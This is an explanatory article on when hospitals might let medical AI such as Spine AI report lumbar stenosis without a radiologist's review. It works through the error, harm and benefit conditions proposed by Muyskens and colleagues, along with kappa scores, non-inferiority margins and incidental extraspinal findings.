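# When Medicine Can Remove the Human from the Loop: Error Rates, Harm and the Benefits of Automation

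## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop in medicine?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate risks, suggest treatments and draft notes. They usually keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a clinician must review or approve the AI's output before it affects a patient. Many doctors and ethicists consider this check necessary for medical AI to be acceptable. Others have begun to argue that hospitals could drop the check for some tasks if the AI makes no more errors than experts do, its errors do little harm and patients benefit enough from the change.

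The phrase is vaguer than it sounds. Take a patient with lower back pain whose doctor suspects lumbar spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the channels in the lower spine that can squeeze the nerves running through them. Muyskens, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *When can we Kick (Some) Humans “Out of the Loop”?*, divide this patient's care into seven steps:

1. The first visit to the doctor.
2. Scanning the patient.
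3. Segmenting the scan, which means marking out the parts of the spine in the image.
4. Grading how narrow the spine is at each location.
5. Generating the diagnosis of stenosis.
6. Judging the prognosis.
7. Recommending a treatment.

For the patient, all seven steps make up one loop. Steps 2 to 5 form a smaller loop that belongs to radiology. Muyskens and colleagues call it a sub-loop, a separable part of the care that can run without a human while people keep their roles in the other steps. A clinician or surgeon still handles steps 1, 6 and 7.

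The software in this case, Spine AI, comes from a team in Singapore that includes James Hallinan, one of the paper's five authors. It is a neural network that grades narrowing in the central canal, the recesses at its sides and the openings where nerves leave the spine. In the version the team tested, a radiologist stays in the loop. The program lays boxes with its grades over the MRI images, the radiologist changes any that look wrong, and the program can write the report only after the radiologist has reviewed them all. Muyskens and colleagues argue that a future version could send its report to the surgeon without that review.

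Not much else would change. Somebody still has to put the patient in the scanner, so step 2 still involves a human, and the surgeon still sees both the patient and the scan. A critic could fairly object that no human has left the loop, and Muyskens and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They accept that they are taking only some humans out of one loop, but reply that even this removes the second pair of eyes and breaks with the assumption that nobody should ever do so. They also concede that "in the loop" has no standard meaning.

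How bold the proposal looks depends on what the sub-loop produces. Muyskens and colleagues describe Spine AI as a measuring tool that does not recommend treatment. That description fits steps 3 and 4, but step 5 is a diagnosis, and surgeons may rely on a diagnosis from radiology in a way they would not rely on measurements.

### How closely the human watches

Humans can leave a sub-loop gradually. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 lumbar scans a month through such a program (an invented figure).

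A human is in the loop in the proper sense when, for example, a radiologist opens all 1,000 scans and signs each report before it goes out. The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025) has a stricter version, "physician-in-the-loop", which requires a licensed doctor, not just any user, to review every AI output before it affects care.

The system might also send out reports without waiting for approval, while a radiologist monitors them and steps in when something looks wrong. This is usually called human on the loop. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) distinguishes it from human in the loop, where the system cannot run without the person. Supervision of this kind works only if there is time to intervene. A spine report may wait days for the surgeon's appointment, so a radiologist who spots a mistake the same afternoon can still withdraw the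 report. But when a pump adjusts a drug every few minutes, a mistake may reach the patient before anyone reads the log.

An audit is an even looser form of oversight. Suppose 1,000 reports go out in a month, and a radiologist rereads fifty of them at the end. This checks the program but does very little for individual patients, because 950 get no second look and the other fifty get theirs late. The audit can also miss serious errors. If the program gets 2% of scans badly wrong, there is a better than one in three chance that a random sample of fifty will include none of those scans.

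The hospital could also skip the audit, and look into a report only when a patient or a surgeon complains.

An AI is autonomous when its output takes effect without a human reviewing that case. By this definition, the audited and unwatched programs are both autonomous. The supervised program is harder to classify because it acts autonomously in every case the radiologist lets pass unread. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, is a real example of an autonomous AI. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* places it at the level of full automation.

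### A published scale

Several groups have tried to divide human involvement into levels. One scale that matters in practice comes from the American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes American doctors use to report their services for payment. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the code set's editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts software into three classes by its output.

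Assistive software supplies data, such as a mark on a suspicious area, and leaves the interpretation to the doctor. Augmentative software calculates a new result, such as a risk score or a grade, for the doctor to use. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion with no doctor involved at the time. It has three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a doctor accepts or rejects. At Level II, a doctor must have a reasonable opportunity to stop the software before it acts. At Level III, the software acts by itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes.

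Spine AI, as tested, looks augmentative, because it produces a grade of narrowing that the radiologist then uses. If the program issued the diagnosis without the radiologist, it would probably move to Level I, since the surgeon would still decide what to do about it. A program can therefore count as autonomous on the AMA's scale even when a doctor weighs every case. The scale has no place for a program that no doctor oversees, because even at Level III a doctor has to review how the program is doing. The levels also don't measure danger, so software that diagnoses a narrowed spine and software that diagnoses a brain haemorrhage would share a level if their outputs played the same part in care. Despite these limits, the scale is in use. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* counts 43 billing codes that follow it, up from one in 2021.

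Other automation scales borrow from self-driving cars. In *Levels of Autonomous Radiology*, Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022) describe a scale from Level 0, where a radiologist does everything by hand, to Level 5, where AI takes a case from first diagnosis to finished report. Some of them work for a company that sells imaging AI, yet they predict that human radiologists will make the final decision, which is hard to reconcile with full automation at Level 5.

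Few systems have reached high levels of autonomy in practice. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) identified 8,532 AI trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, only 184 of which test systems that can adjust a treatment without a human reviewing each decision. Of those, 125 test systems that control blood glucose in people with diabetes. One of the others lets a learning algorithm dose an anaesthetic during surgical abortions and compares it with experienced anaesthetists.

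Glucose suits this kind of control because the software gets a steady stream of new readings and can correct a bad dose. A program that grades a spine scan reads the image once and gets no such feedback, so an error may go unnoticed for months. The figure of 184 is rough because Rokach had language models sort most of the trials based on their registry entries. It probably also leaves out some programs that read images alone, because the top level in that study is for systems that change a treatment.

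### Two ways of being wrong

A program that reads scans can flag stenosis in a patient who has none, which is a false positive, or clear a patient who has it, which is a false negative. Two numbers describe how well it avoids these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. Prevalence is the share of the tested group who have the condition, so it describes the patients rather than the program.

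In this invented example, a program with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity reads the scans of 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have stenosis.

| | Has stenosis | No stenosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags | 90 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 270 |
| Program clears | 10 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 270 patients whom the program flags, only 90, or one in three, have stenosis, even though the program finds 90% of cases. The group without stenosis is nine times as large as the group with it, so false alarms outnumber correctly flagged cases.

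If the same program assesses 1,000 patients from a specialist back clinic, where 400 have stenosis, it finds 360 of them, misses 40, and raises 120 false alarms among the other 600. Three flags in four are now correct, but an all-clear is less reassuring. Of the 520 patients the program clears, 40 have the condition (about 8%), compared with 10 out of 730 (a little over 1%) in the first group. Ghuwalewala and colleagues list a change in prevalence among the causes of "model decay", the loss of performance that can occur once an AI is in use, sometimes suddenly when it moves to a new site.

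A single error rate leaves out nearly all of this. The program in the table makes 190 mistakes, an error rate of 19%. A program that cleared every patient without looking at the scan would make only 100 mistakes, or 10%, but it would miss every case of stenosis. The claim that an AI errs no more often than a radiologist is therefore of little use unless we know which errors it covers, and among which patients. Real spine reports also grade the narrowing at several places instead of answering yes or no, so somebody has to decide how large a disagreement over a grade counts as an error.

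### Why the check became the norm

Muyskens and colleagues trace the norm of keeping a human in the loop to safety, accountability and trust. A trained person may notice when the software is wrong. Somebody also has to answer for harm to a patient, and a signature on the report helps to settle who. On trust, they cite the ethicist Joshua Hatherley, who argues that trust in medicine as an institution requires clinicians to have ultimate responsibility for diagnoses. The Spine AI team wrote in 2021 that neither radiologists nor clinicians were likely to accept a fully automated system.

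These reasons can require different people. Safety requires someone who looks at the scan and can tell when the program is wrong, and experiments can test whether people manage this. Accountability requires someone who answers for the outcome, which could be the surgeon, even one who never questioned the grading. Trust depends partly on what patients believe is happening, and many of them never meet the radiologist.

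Medical bodies mostly still want a human to check AI's work. The WMA wants a doctor to review all AI outputs, but the same statement accepts that AI may work independently in specific, well-defined tasks so long as a human remains accountable, and these two positions are in tension. The AMA's framework of August 2026, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, aims to preserve the physician's core responsibilities as the technology changes. Its chief executive, John Whyte, was blunter, telling Owens (2026) in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "physicians have to be in the loop". The Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists asks its members to supervise AI closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*. European Union law requires human oversight of high-risk AI, as Lazaros and colleagues note.

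In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper on a different approach, which is to assess devices that use generative AI much as the medical profession assesses physicians. The same week, *JAMA* published an opinion piece co-written by the former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, which Owens describes as the opposite of the AMA's case. Emanuel and his co-authors predict that autonomous AI better than doctors will be ready for some clinical work by 2030, and warn that keeping a human in the loop may lead to worse outcomes for patients.

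## Which conditions have been proposed for removing the human?

Predictions that AI will do some clinical work better than doctors by 2030 don't tell a hospital which work to hand over. Muyskens and colleagues propose a test for deciding. They build it up from the Spine AI case because, in their view, medical AI tools differ too much for broad generalisations to fit them all. The argument runs roughly like this:

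1. Requiring a human check has an opportunity cost. It uses radiologists' time and delays diagnoses, and where radiologists are scarce, some scans go unread.
2. A hospital may remove the human from a sub-loop if (a) the AI is at least as effective as a human at the task, for example because its error rate is equal to or lower than that of human experts; (b) the risk to patients, or to anyone else involved, is low if the AI errs; and (c) the wellbeing gained from the speed, accuracy and cost-efficiency of automation is high.
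3. Spine AI grades narrowing of the spine as well as human experts do.
4. A wrong grade puts the patient at little risk, because stenosis is not life-threatening and a surgeon sees the patient before anyone operates.
5. Automating the grading would bring a large gain, because many people have the condition and reading their scans is slow and costly.
6. So a hospital may let Spine AI read these scans without a radiologist.

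Parts (a), (b) and (c) are the error condition, the harm condition and the benefit condition.

Someone could accept the rule in premise 2 and still doubt that Spine AI satisfies it. Muyskens and colleagues support premise 5, for instance, partly by saying that 103 million people, or 11% of the world's population, have lumbar stenosis, but 103 million is only a little over 1%. They are also unclear about when the radiologist could be removed. They write that Spine AI already performs as well as an expert, but concede that the limits of current AI make it hard to remove the radiologist without serious concerns about safety, reliability and accountability. They therefore apply their argument to a likely future in which the technology has improved.

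### What the numbered list leaves out

The paper's abstract includes a fourth condition, that the task is "not essentially or importantly human". The numbered list omits it, but Muyskens and colleagues return to the idea a few paragraphs later. They describe grading scans as mundane and repetitive, unlike art or writing, and argue that radiologists who stop doing it lose no real chance to develop important human qualities.

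That version of the condition protects the worker, and one that protected the patient would rule out different tasks. For example, an AI that explains test results could pass all three numbered conditions if it were as accurate as a doctor, its clumsy phrases did no lasting harm, and it saved the hospital thousands of hours. Many people would still want a person to tell them that they have cancer. Muyskens and colleagues doubt that patients always put human contact ahead of efficacy and efficiency, which may be why the fourth condition gets so little space.

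The three conditions also don't mention bias. A program could match experts on average, do much worse for one ethnic group, and still meet the conditions as worded. Muyskens and colleagues discuss bias earlier, as one of five common worries about medical AI (opacity, safety, bias, accountability and trust), and argue that none of them is a strong objection to Spine AI. For example, the program highlights the part of the scan behind each grade, and its training data included Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian patients. They still want more research on whether it performs equally well elsewhere. The argument for Spine AI therefore depends on these earlier answers as well as on the three conditions.

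### Enough, or merely required?

Conditions for removing the human can be sufficient (meeting them all is enough to justify removal), necessary (failing any one means the human must stay), or both. Muyskens and colleagues mostly write as if theirs are sufficient. They argue that removing the human is "morally permissible and even desirable" where the conditions hold. They go further when discussing public fear of AI, predicting that resistance should fade once people understand the low risks and high rewards, and that there would then be no moral or practical reason to avoid autonomous AI in cases that meet the conditions.

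This strong claim rests on a list that changes between the abstract and the body. The abstract introduces its four conditions with "e.g.", so they are examples, and other conditions may matter too.

It is less clear whether the conditions are necessary. Muyskens and colleagues call them a guide to when keeping a human is or isn't important, which suggests that failing one should count against automation. But their own examples suggest that automation can be justified even when a condition isn't met. In a hospital with no radiologist, the alternative to the program may be no reading at all, so a program somewhat worse than a specialist could still help patients. It would fail the error condition as worded, because that condition compares the AI with human experts rather than with the care available. Muyskens and colleagues also cite as a precedent a Hong Kong trial of software that looks for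 bleeding inside the skull, which they describe as having no human in the loop. Such bleeding is far more dangerous than stenosis, so the trial would be an odd precedent if the harm condition were a strict requirement.

The conditions seem intended to be sufficient, with some room for trade-offs when one fails. How much room is unclear, because the paper gives no numbers for "low" risk or "high" gain. It therefore offers little help to a hospital whose AI meets only two of the three conditions, which is likely to be a common situation.

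The benefit condition may be there because removing the human can have drawbacks that the conditions on error rates and harm don't measure, such as the loss of whatever else the radiologist was doing. A large benefit would help to make up for those drawbacks. Otherwise, even a small benefit might seem enough to justify removing the human when an AI makes no more errors than experts do and its errors do little harm.

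### How the developers tested Spine AI

In *Deep Learning Model for Automated Detection and Classification of Central Canal*, Hallinan, Zhu and colleagues (2021) built the program from the scans of 446 patients. Its first neural network finds the places where nerves could be squeezed, and its second grades each place as normal, mild, moderate or severe. Four radiologists labelled the scans it learned from. The team left out patients with scoliosis or metal implants in the spine, and scans of poor quality, so the results don't cover some of the harder cases a hospital would see.

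For the main test, the team set aside the scans of 50 patients. A radiologist with 31 years of experience graded them, and the team treated these grades as the correct answers. The program and two other specialists, one of them Hallinan, graded the same scans.

The results are kappa scores, which measure how far two readers agree beyond what luck would produce. If p₀ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

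κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Here are the scores against the senior radiologist, with the four grades merged into two (normal or mild, and moderate or severe):

| Place in the spine | Specialist with 5 years' experience | Specialist with 9 years' experience (Hallinan) | Spine AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central canal | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
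| Recesses at the sides | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Openings where nerves leave | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

All of these are very high. The program ties with one specialist at the side recesses and scores slightly lower everywhere else, so it did a little worse than Muyskens and colleagues suggest when they write that it did as well as or better than an expert. On another 100 scans from outside the original set, the program scored 0.95 to 0.96. It also has to find each place before it can grade it. It found 84.5% of the nerve openings, about the same as the less experienced specialist (83.9%) but far fewer than Hallinan (97.1%).

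Kappa is not an error rate, and its value depends on how one estimates chance agreement. Suppose two radiologists look at the same 100 places and each calls ten of them narrowed. They agree on five narrowed places and 85 normal ones, so their observed agreement (p₀) is 0.90. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar version, estimates chance agreement as 0.82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), which gives a score of 0.44. The Spine AI team used a version named after the statistician Kilem Gwet. For a two-way grading like this one, it estimates chance agreement as only 0.18 (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), which gives a score of 0.88. Gwet's version is useful because Cohen's can drop sharply when one answer is rare, even if the readers agree on nearly everything. But few people would guess from a score of 0.88 that each radiologist had confirmed only half of the narrowed places the other found.

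### What happened when radiologists used it

*Improved Productivity Using Deep Learning-assisted Reporting for Lumbar Spine MRI* (Lim, Makmur and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the program helps radiologists read scans. Eight radiologists with 2 to 13 years of experience in spine MRI graded the scans of 25 patients with the program and without it. They waited a month between rounds so they would be less likely to remember the images. An outside specialist with 32 years of experience supplied the correct answers.

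Muyskens and colleagues sum up the gain as a rise in kappa from 0.6 to 0.9 for trainees and general radiologists, which would bring them level with a specialist in spine imaging. When the two groups sorted the nerve openings into all four grades, however, general radiologists went from 0.39 to 0.71 and trainees from 0.39 to 0.70, a big improvement but still well short of 0.9.

Neither study removed the radiologist from patient care. Hallinan and colleagues scored the program alone, but on stored scans, and no patient's care depended on the result. Lim and colleagues found gains for radiologists working with the program, so their results could equally support keeping both. To measure the effect of removing the radiologist, a hospital would have to send some reports to surgeons unreviewed, compare them with reviewed ones, and track the patients' outcomes.

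The developers didn't recommend removal either. Hallinan and colleagues proposed semi-automated reporting under a radiologist's supervision, although their objection to full automation was about what doctors would accept. Hallinan also co-wrote the later case for going without the radiologist. In September 2024, four months after the ethics paper appeared, the National University Hospital in Singapore, where he works, announced that it had tried the program on more than 50 patients since June, with radiologists still inspecting the grades (NUH, 2024).

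### Reworking the saving

Muyskens and colleagues estimate that the program cuts the time to report a scan from about 10 minutes to 3. Singapore does roughly 67,000 lumbar MRI scans a year, so saving 7 minutes on each would save about 7,817 hours, worth about S$780,000 at S$100 an hour for a radiologist.

The arithmetic is right, but the 7 minutes did not come from the experiment. Lim and colleagues measured average times of 124 to 274 seconds per scan without the program and 47 to 71 seconds with it. NUH's announcement contains both sets of figures. It describes the 10 minutes as the time a radiologist may need to assess 25 places in the spine and then write a report. The experiment timed only the diagnosis, which may explain much of the gap. Reading times also vary widely between settings. Novice radiologists at another Singapore hospital, Sengkang General, took about 23 minutes per scan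 without a different AI tool and 9 minutes with it, according to Radiology Business' *Artificial intelligence significantly reduces lumbar spine MRI interpretation times*.

A bigger problem with using the S$780,000 to argue for removal is that a hospital saves that amount while the radiologist still checks every scan. Removing the radiologist would also save the time spent on each check, which is 3 minutes in the estimate and about one minute in the experiment. The table applies both sets of times to 67,000 scans at S$100 an hour.

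| | Time per scan | Hours a year | Value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved by assistance, as estimated | 7 minutes | 7,817 | S$782,000 |
| Saved by assistance, slowest readers in the experiment | 203 seconds | 3,778 | S$378,000 |
| Saved by assistance, fastest readers in the experiment | 77 seconds | 1,433 | S$143,000 |
| Added by removing the radiologist, as estimated | 3 minutes | 3,350 | S$335,000 |
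| Added by removing the radiologist, from the experiment | 47 to 71 seconds | 875 to 1,321 | S$87,000 to S$132,000 |

(The row for the fastest readers assumes that the same people were fastest with and without the program. None of the rows subtracts the cost of the software.)

On these figures, the check costs between S$1.30 and S$5 per scan, which is modest for a country as rich as Singapore if the check is useful. Besides taking radiologists' time, the check delays results. A scan that needs one minute of a radiologist's attention may wait weeks for it, and removing the check removes that wait. Muyskens and colleagues give most weight to poorer countries, where the wait can last for months.

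### The surgeon who stays

In reply to the objection that nobody has really left the loop, Muyskens and colleagues also make the practical point that a given population would need fewer radiologists. If a change lets a hospital employ fewer radiologists, it has removed people from the work, whether or not one calls that taking the human out of the loop.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns safety. Premise 4 assumes that the surgeon will limit the damage from a wrong grade. Surgeons who reread every scan closely will catch errors, but they take over the radiologist's work, and much of the saving disappears. If they rely on the program's report instead, the saving remains, but they no longer provide much of a check on the image.

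Muyskens and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because a surgeon can stop a bad decision without noticing that the program's grade is wrong. Jonathan Tan, an orthopaedic surgeon at NUH, explained in the hospital's announcement that doctors decide on treatment mainly from symptoms and clinical judgement, since some people with a narrowed spine feel no discomfort. A patient whom the program wrongly flags, and whose legs don't hurt, is therefore unlikely to have surgery. This protects patients from false positives better than from false negatives, which Muyskens and colleagues discuss much less. It also does little about problems outside the spine. *It is Not Time to Kick Out Radiologists* (Nakamura, Sonoda and colleagues, 2024) points out that Spine AI would ignore such problems, including a tumour at the edge of the image.

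The surgeon's role also limits how widely the example applies. Muyskens and colleagues expect their conditions to hold in other cases, and they may, but Spine AI is used in the middle of a patient's care, with a doctor before it and another after it. An AI that renews a prescription acts at the end. If it makes a mistake, the next person to deal with the result may be the patient, so the harm condition would need some other support.

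### How later guidance has used the proposal

Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) drew on the proposal when they reviewed Singapore's rules in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*. They compared nine official documents, four on AI and medical software and five codes of professional ethics, with a list of nine ethical risks by Savulescu and others. One gap they found was that the country's AI in Healthcare Guidelines don't explain when full automation is appropriate. They recommend filling this gap, and cite Muyskens and colleagues for the principle that automation should increase only when the likely benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

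This replaces three separate conditions with a single weighing of benefits against risks, and the word "only" makes a favorable result a requirement. An AI that misses slightly more cases than specialists do, but returns its results the same day instead of four months later, would fail the error condition yet might easily pass the weighing. The newer version is more flexible, but it also makes it easier for a hospital to convince itself that automation is justified.

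The review is by academics who describe their recommendations as prompts for thinking about policy, not strong prescriptions. They work at the university centre that produced the original proposal, so their paper is weak evidence that the idea has spread. *Emerging regulatory policy issues*, from Singapore's Ministry of Health, describes the updated guidelines in more traditional terms, in which AI is meant to augment and empower healthcare professionals.

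Other work suggests conditions missing from the original list. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues mention a proposed European charter that would give patients a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions. A patient could then insist on a human even when an AI met all three conditions. Nichol and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, asked a panel of experts how established principles of research ethics apply to trials of AI that works without a specialist's oversight. The panel's nine recommendations cover topics including consent, data transparency and patients' access to care after the AI has given its result.

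That last item shows how a program could be accurate and still do little good. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, a commentary on the panel's work, warns that a positive result can shift burdens onto patients or onto services that can't cope. If an AI correctly flags 1,000 people for a clinic that has 200 appointments, 800 of them are warned but have to wait to be seen.

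## When is an AI's error rate as good as a human's?

The error condition is meant to establish whether an AI performs well enough for its accuracy to benefit anyone. Muyskens and colleagues compare the AI first with "a human" and then with "human experts", but an ordinary reader's error rate can be very different from an expert's. The wording also leaves open what the task includes, which mistakes count, and whose scans go into the comparison.

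For Spine AI, a completed version might say that when grading the central canal on this hospital's scans, the program misses no more cases of moderate or severe narrowing, and raises no more false alarms, than the general radiologists who would otherwise do the grading. It would also say that this is true for older patients and for each ethnic group, as well as on average. If any part of this claim is changed, a program that met it may no longer do so.

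### The choice of human

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) asked people and AI models to name the diagnosis in 50 cases from the images. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees averaged 45%, and the best AI model, GPT-5, scored 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore meets the error condition when compared with trainees, but scores 32 points below the board-certified radiologists.

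Comparing an AI with experts makes sense if the patient would otherwise get an expert, but many patients wouldn't. General radiologists working alone graded the nerve openings poorly in the Spine AI experiment, so a program could be much less accurate than a spine specialist and still improve on the reading that most patients receive.

Nakamura and colleagues argue against comparing the AI with no reading when a hospital has no radiologist, because countries short of radiologists would do far better to send their scans to radiologists elsewhere (teleradiology). If that service exists and is affordable, the AI should be compared with the distant radiologist, taking into account the delay and the fee. But the service may not exist. They cite a review of "current and former" teleradiology systems in Africa, and the word "former" suggests that some of them didn't last.

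Another option is to compare the AI with a written standard. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, propose that software reporting chest X-rays without a human should at least meet the UK Royal College of Radiologists' standards for the people who report them. A standard doesn't vary with who takes part in a study, but someone has to turn it into numbers first.

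### Missed cases and false alarms

An AI can miss fewer abnormalities than radiologists but raise more false alarms. Researchers at Northwell Health, an American hospital network, ran software from the company Aidoc on 3,856 brain scans to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries. The radiologists never saw the software's alerts. Russo reports in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* that the software found 84.6% of the aneurysms, while the radiologists found 71.8%. However, only 78.2% of the software's alerts were correct, compared with 92.7% of the radiologists' findings. Those percentages and Russo's counts give the following totals.

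| | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aneurysms found | 140 | 165 |
| Aneurysms missed | 55 | 30 |
| False alarms | 11 | 46 |
| All errors | 66 | 76 |

The AI missed far fewer aneurysms but made more errors overall. If "error rate" means all mistakes divided by all scans, the AI fails the error condition.

Adding the two kinds of mistake together treats a missed aneurysm as no worse than a false alarm, which few doctors would accept. To compare the AI with the radiologists, somebody has to decide how many false alarms a miss counts as. If that number is *w*, the AI's total is 30*w* + 46 and the radiologists' is 55*w* + 11, so the AI does better when *w* is above 1.4. Most people would probably set *w* much higher than that, though they might set it lower for very small aneurysms, which made up many of the AI's extra finds and don't all need treatment.

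The same problem arises when software writes whole reports. These reports can leave out a real finding (an omission) or include one that isn't there (a commission). Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies of such software in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*. They found that the studies counted these errors too inconsistently for their results to be combined, and judged none of the studies to be at low risk of bias.

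### How close is close enough?

No study can show that two error rates are exactly equal, because every result depends partly on which patients happened to be in it. Researchers use a non-inferiority test instead. They choose a margin, the largest shortfall they are willing to accept, and then check whether the data rule out anything worse. For sensitivity, the difference is

D = sensitivity of the AI − sensitivity of the humans

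and the AI is non-inferior if

D − 1.96 × SE > −δ

where δ is the margin and SE is the standard error, a measure of how much D would vary by chance from one study to the next. The left-hand side is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data.

When the AI and a radiologist read the same scans, only the cases on which they differ affect D. If *n* patients have the condition, and the radiologist alone finds *b* of them while the AI alone finds *c*, then

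D = (c − b) / n and SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In an invented study of 500 patients with stenosis, the radiologist detects 460 cases (92%) and the AI detects 450 (90%). Only the radiologist detects 30 of the cases, and only the AI detects another 20. D is then −2 percentage points and SE is 1.41 points, so the interval runs from −4.8 to +0.8. If the researchers chose a margin of 5 points, the AI passes because the interval excludes a shortfall that large. If they chose 3 points, it fails because the interval extends below −3.

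The table keeps the proportions the same and changes only the size of the study.

| Patients with stenosis | D (points) | 95% confidence interval | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2 | −10.7 to +6.7 | Fails | Fails |
| 500 | −2 | −4.8 to +0.8 | Passes | Fails |
| 2,000 | −2 | −3.4 to −0.6 | Passes | Fails |

With 50 patients, a developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" from the radiologist, but the data would also fit an AI that misses ten more patients in every hundred. With 2,000 patients, the whole interval lies below zero, so the AI is almost certainly worse than the radiologist, yet it still counts as non-inferior with a margin of 5 points. "Non-inferior" means "not worse by more than we said we would tolerate", though people often read it as "just as good".

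Researchers have to fix the margin in advance. Otherwise, they could see the −4.8 in the middle row and choose a margin of 5 points to fit it. The choice is also partly ethical, because a margin of 5 points allows up to 500 extra missed cases among 10,000 patients with stenosis.

Muyskens and colleagues give no margin by which the AI's error rate may exceed the human rate. Read literally, "equal to or lower than" sets the margin at zero, and then an AI exactly as good as the radiologists would pass only about one study in forty, by luck. The condition needs some margin to be usable. It also needs one for specificity, since a program can raise its sensitivity by flagging more people.

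Real results can be just as sensitive to the choice of margin. In one chest X-ray study that Huang and colleagues describe, 18.5% of 8,580 AI reports missed something, compared with 17.8% of radiologists' reports. If we treat the two sets of reports as independent, which is a simplification, the AI's miss rate is estimated to be between 0.5 percentage points lower and 1.8 points higher than the radiologists'. The AI would therefore count as no worse than the radiologists under a margin of 2 points, but not under a margin of 1.

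### Who decides what was on the scan

To count errors at all, researchers need a reference standard, meaning whatever they treat as the correct answer. Their choice can favour either side.

A study that treats the radiologist's original report as the correct answer can't detect the radiologist's errors. In the aneurysm study, the 55 real aneurysms that only the AI found would have counted as false alarms, and the share of the AI's alerts that were correct would have dropped from 78% to 52%. The researchers avoided this by asking specialist neuroradiologists to settle the disagreements.

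The bias can also favor the program. Suppose the radiologists at one hospital tend to call borderline narrowing "moderate" where most others would call it "mild". A program trained on their labels will learn to do the same. If the same radiologists then label the test scans, the program will be scored as correct when it agrees with them, and an outside radiologist who reads the scans correctly will appear to make mistakes.

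Reviewing only the disagreements leaves out aneurysms that both the AI and the radiologist missed. If there were another 20 of these, the AI's true sensitivity would be 77% and the radiologists' 65%, both worse than the published figures. *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, which describes a company study by Mosaic Clinical Technologies, has a similar gap. Panels of radiologists reviewed a sample of the scans on which the software or the original report had flagged something, without knowing which of the two a finding came from. The company says that its models' error rates were comparable to or lower than the radiologists', but that comparison leaves out findings that both missed.

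Researchers can sometimes avoid relying on expert opinion by waiting to see what happens to patients. One team used AI to measure how much blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat, based on heart MRI scans from 27,382 people. The team followed them for a median of 5.6 years, during which 3,458 died. The AI's measurements predicted the deaths slightly better than those in clinicians' routine reports, according to International Business Times Australia's *AI Analyzes Cardiac MRI Scans in 3 Seconds*. But people die for many reasons unrelated to this measurement, so a method could be clearly more accurate and still predict deaths only a little better.

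### The rest of the image

The sharpest dispute over Spine AI is about what the task includes. Nakamura and colleagues, radiologists and AI researchers in Japan, accept that the program may measure spines well, but object that this is only part of reading the scan. A lumbar MRI also shows parts of the kidneys, the aorta and other organs, and radiologists look at all of it, whatever the referring doctor asked. They also check the spine for problems other than narrowing, such as cancer that has spread to the bone, and compare the images with older scans and the patient's records.

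Nakamura and colleagues write that about 5% of lumbar MRIs reveal something clinically significant outside the spine. A radiologist would mention it in the report or telephone the referring doctor, but Spine AI would do nothing. Without the radiologist, surgeons would have to look for these problems themselves, which Nakamura and colleagues consider too heavy a burden. Late detection could also harm people other than the patient, for instance if the scan showed active tuberculosis.

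The 5% comes from *Prevalence of Incidental Extraspinal Findings on MR Imaging of the Lumbar Spine* (Broadhurst, Gibbons and colleagues, 2024), which pooled earlier studies and put the prevalence of clinically significant findings at 5.4%. Its summary is ambiguous because it concludes that 5% *of findings* are significant, rather than 5% of scans. If the figure does refer to findings, between 1% and 2% of patients would be affected.

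Two large studies help check both the number and the assumption that radiologists report what they see. *Extraspinal findings prevalence and clinical significance in 4250 lumbar spine MRI exams* (Khasawneh, Mohaidat and colleagues, 2021) re-examined scans from a Jordanian hospital, and *Extra-spinal incidental findings at lumbar spine MRI in the general population* (Quattrocchi, Giona and colleagues, 2013) re-examined 3,000 scans in Rome. Both teams then looked up what the original reports had said.

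| | Significant findings per 1,000 scans | Of these, in the original report |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues' argument | 50 | Assumed to be all or most |
| Jordan | 31 | 13 |
| Rome | 25 | 3 |

(The Rome row counts patients in the most serious category only, and the two teams defined significance differently.)

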